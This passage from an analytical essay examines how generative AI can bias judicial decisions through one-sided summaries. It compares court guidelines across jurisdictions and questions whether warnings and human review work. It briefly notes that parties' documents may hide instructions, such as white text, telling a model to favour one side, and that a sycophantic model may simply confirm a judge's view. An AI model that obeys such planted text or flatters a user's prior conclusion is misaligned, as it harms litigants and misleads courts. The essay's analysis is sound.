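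All of these remedies depend on someone being able to identify an error. Suppose a model drafts the facts of an eviction case. One version reads, "The tenant stopped paying rent in March and has not paid since." Another reads, "After reporting mould four times without a reply, the tenant withheld rent from March." Both can be accurate, down to every date and citation, but a judge who reads only the first may see a simple case of non-payment. Checking the citations would not reveal the omission. The tenant could complain on appeal that the court ignored the mould, but could not show that a model, let alone the wording of a prompt, caused the omission.

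The known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often AI biases judgments, but they show that text can pass through a court unread or barely read. A judge who misses a nonexistent case when reviewing a text is unlikely to catch a one-sided summary, which is much harder to spot.

Wingate's faulty order survives as an attachment to a later motion, so it can be compared with the second version, which is rarely possible. The comparison would show which passages were removed once people checked them. But his chambers wrote the second version after publishing the first, when changing the result would have been embarrassing, so finding the same result in both would not rule out AI influence.

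### Which step the rules address

Courts and legislatures have responded with measures ranging from advice to binding law. Quebec's four levels of court issued joint guidelines on 31 August 2026 (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*). American federal judges received interim guidance in July 2025 (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Judges in England and Wales have had guidance since December 2023, revised in October 2025. Colombia's Constitutional Court set out principles for judges in ruling T-323 of 2024. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems designed for courts. A New York bill of November 2026 would punish judges for citing invented law.

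| Rule | Force | On the prompt | On the model's answer | On the judge's use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations | Check parties' documents for hidden instructions | Verify it against the source | Keep AI out of reasoning, weighing evidence and writing reasons |
| US federal interim guidance | Recommendations | Nothing specific | Verify all of it | Don't delegate core judicial functions |
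| England and Wales guidance | Advice | Answers depend on the prompt | Check it before relying on it | Avoid AI for legal analysis |
| Colombia, T-323 | Court ruling | Nothing specific | Verify it | Don't let AI replace the judge's reasoning; disclose its use |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with court provisions postponed | Nothing specific | Suppliers must meet standards for data and accuracy | Systems must help users stay aware of automation bias |
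| New York bill | Proposal | Nothing | Nothing | Discipline for citing invented authority |

The courts' rules pay the least attention to the prompt. The English guidance at least warns judges that the quality of an answer depends on the prompt, and that even the best prompt can produce a biased answer. Quebec's courts warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to favour one side. This is a real risk, but a party's open advocacy also goes into the prompt and may sway the answer. None of these rules tells judges to phrase a question both ways or to ask for the best case for each side.

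Quebec comes closest, with an optional checklist attached to the guidelines. Judges can use it to check whether their instructions to the model are meant to interpret facts, assess credibility or steer the reasoning. If they are, or if the judge is unsure, the courts advise against using the model that way. This advice would apply to a prompt such as "explain why this claimant is not credible". But a judge might think a request to summarize "the tenant's refusal to pay" is acceptable, without noticing that "refusal" is already an interpretation.

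The guidelines also allow a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. The courts distinguish descriptive selection (reporting what someone said and in what order) from normative selection (deciding what is relevant or credible). Only the judge may do normative selection. This distinction is a sensible goal but hard to apply, because anyone who reduces 200 pages of testimony to two must decide what matters, and a model makes those choices before the judge sees anything. The guidelines also allow a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, which is safer because the judge has done the selecting.

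News reports made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reported that AI "cannot be used" for substantive legal reasoning, assessing evidence or drafting those parts of a decision. The French text lists these uses as "not recommended", and the press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls the whole document a set of recommendations. One firmer clause states that judges must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision.

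### Deciding before asking

The Colombian ruling arose from a judgment about whether an autistic child had to pay fees for therapy. The judge, in Cartagena, had asked ChatGPT whether autistic minors are exempt from such fees and quoted its answer that they are. The Constitutional Court found that he had not let AI replace him, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court also told judges to be open about how they use AI and where its output appears in a decision.

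Deciding first keeps the model from choosing the outcome. But a judge who then asks it a yes-or-no question already knows which answer would suit the decision. A "yes" adds little support for that decision, and none if the model is sycophantic. Liu and Li suspect that working in this order reinforces judges' first views in Shenzhen. The Colombian court treated it as a sign that the judge was still in charge, which he was, but he could still have been biased.

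Judges using Quebec's checklist also check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment on AI errors, forming a view first gave people little lasting protection. The record could be more useful because it would preserve the judge's first view. But the checklist is voluntary, and the courts do not ask judges to show the record to anyone.

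The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Suppliers must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

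The Act has two gaps here. Its categories depend on a system's intended use, so it is less clear how they apply to a judge who opens an ordinary chatbot. The duty also concerns relying on AI too much, so it doesn't address a judge who quotes the model when it agrees with them and ignores it when it doesn't, which may seem like independence.

### Punishing the visible errors

Senator Michelle Hinchey's New York bill would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order that contains "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that don't exist, according to Queens Daily Eagle. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session.

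Such a law would give judges a strong reason to look up their citations, which takes little effort and which they should already be doing. The question about the outcome will be much harder to answer. The commission would have the order and the judge's explanation, and most judges in that position would say what Wingate said. The commission could answer the question better if it had drafts, prompts and a note of the judge's provisional view, but the newspaper reports no duty to keep them.

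The bill could also lead judges to check the wrong things. A judge with an hour to review a draft might spend all of it confirming that 30 cases exist and never check whether the summary of the facts is fair. Wingate's new procedure also emphasizes citations. His staff now print every cited case and attach it to the final draft, and a second clerk reviews each draft. The printouts would expose invented cases, but only the second clerk might catch invented allegations, which were also in his order, by reading the complaint.

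### Do bans and warnings work?

A ban doesn't help if staff ignore it, as Neals's intern did. Neals has since put his policy in writing, which makes it harder to misunderstand. But he notes that ordinary legal research tools now have built-in AI that users can't avoid. His citation-checking tool also contains AI. A judge who has banned AI from drafting may therefore still read AI-written summaries in a legal database.

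The Quebec pilot tried to build the limits into the tools. Its organisers configured the tools to refuse requests to draft judgments, help with a decision, interpret legal texts or summarise long documents. They concede that such instructions won't stop a determined user, and six of the 19 judges still reported using the tools for summaries, though these may have been summaries of short texts. Judges can also turn to ChatGPT, which doesn't have these limits, if the tools refuse a request.

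Every session in the pilot opened with a reminder to verify the output. At the end, only nine of the 19 judges agreed that the answers needed significant verification before use. Four disagreed, and they may be right about grammar and translation. Sixteen agreed that the tools had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment. This is weak evidence that the tools didn't influence them, because people are poor at noticing such influence, as the dice experiment showed.

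In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided that the report containing it includes a written warning about the score's limitations. Among other things, the warning must mention that the company keeps its method secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether it overstates the risk of minority offenders.

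Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They showed 878 American laypeople 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had gone on to offend. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. People also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language or telling people how inaccurate the scores were made essentially no difference.

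The warnings had a statistically significant effect on behaviour only when they were combined with strong graphics, feedback and payment for correct answers. People then followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings did not help them find the errors.

The participants were laypeople, and a judge who sees the same warning every week might take it more seriously or stop reading it. The result also differs from that of Vicente and Matute, whose participants copied fewer errors after a general warning. Those participants were sorting images and could see for themselves that the AI was wrong, whereas a judge cannot see that a risk score is wrong by looking at the defendant. A judge could check an LLM's summary against the file, so a warning might work better there, particularly if it included a specific instruction such as "Check whether the summary mentions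 the tenant's complaints" rather than only "AI can make mistakes."

Training judges and publishing prompts also have limits as safeguards. The JudgeGPT trial didn't test whether training protects judges from slanted answers, and judges who publish their prompts, as Judge Newsom did, do so after they have decided the case.

### Review that only looks thorough

Almost every rule above relies on a human to review the model's output and make the final decision. The public seems to find this reassuring, however little the human does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some participants read that a human had decided, some that an algorithm had, and some that a human had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

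*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement in the Dutch law journal NJB, describes research in which people considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge. This gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, whether the review was thorough or brief.

The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The published summary doesn't explain why, but people who expect less fairness from human judges may find a human reviewer less reassuring.

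Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their participants may have reasonably valued having a person who can be held responsible, even if that person seldom intervenes. But the experiments measured how fair the procedure seemed, not whether the reviewer caught any errors, and a court could easily mistake apparent fairness for effective review.

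The last question on Quebec's checklist is whether the planned use of AI could be explained to a colleague, examined by the institution or disclosed to the public without harming confidence in the courts. A judge who had skimmed a model's draft for two minutes could probably answer yes, because "I reviewed it myself" would satisfy most people. To know whether judges review drafts well, a court would have to test them, for example by giving them practice drafts with a known omission and counting how many notice it.
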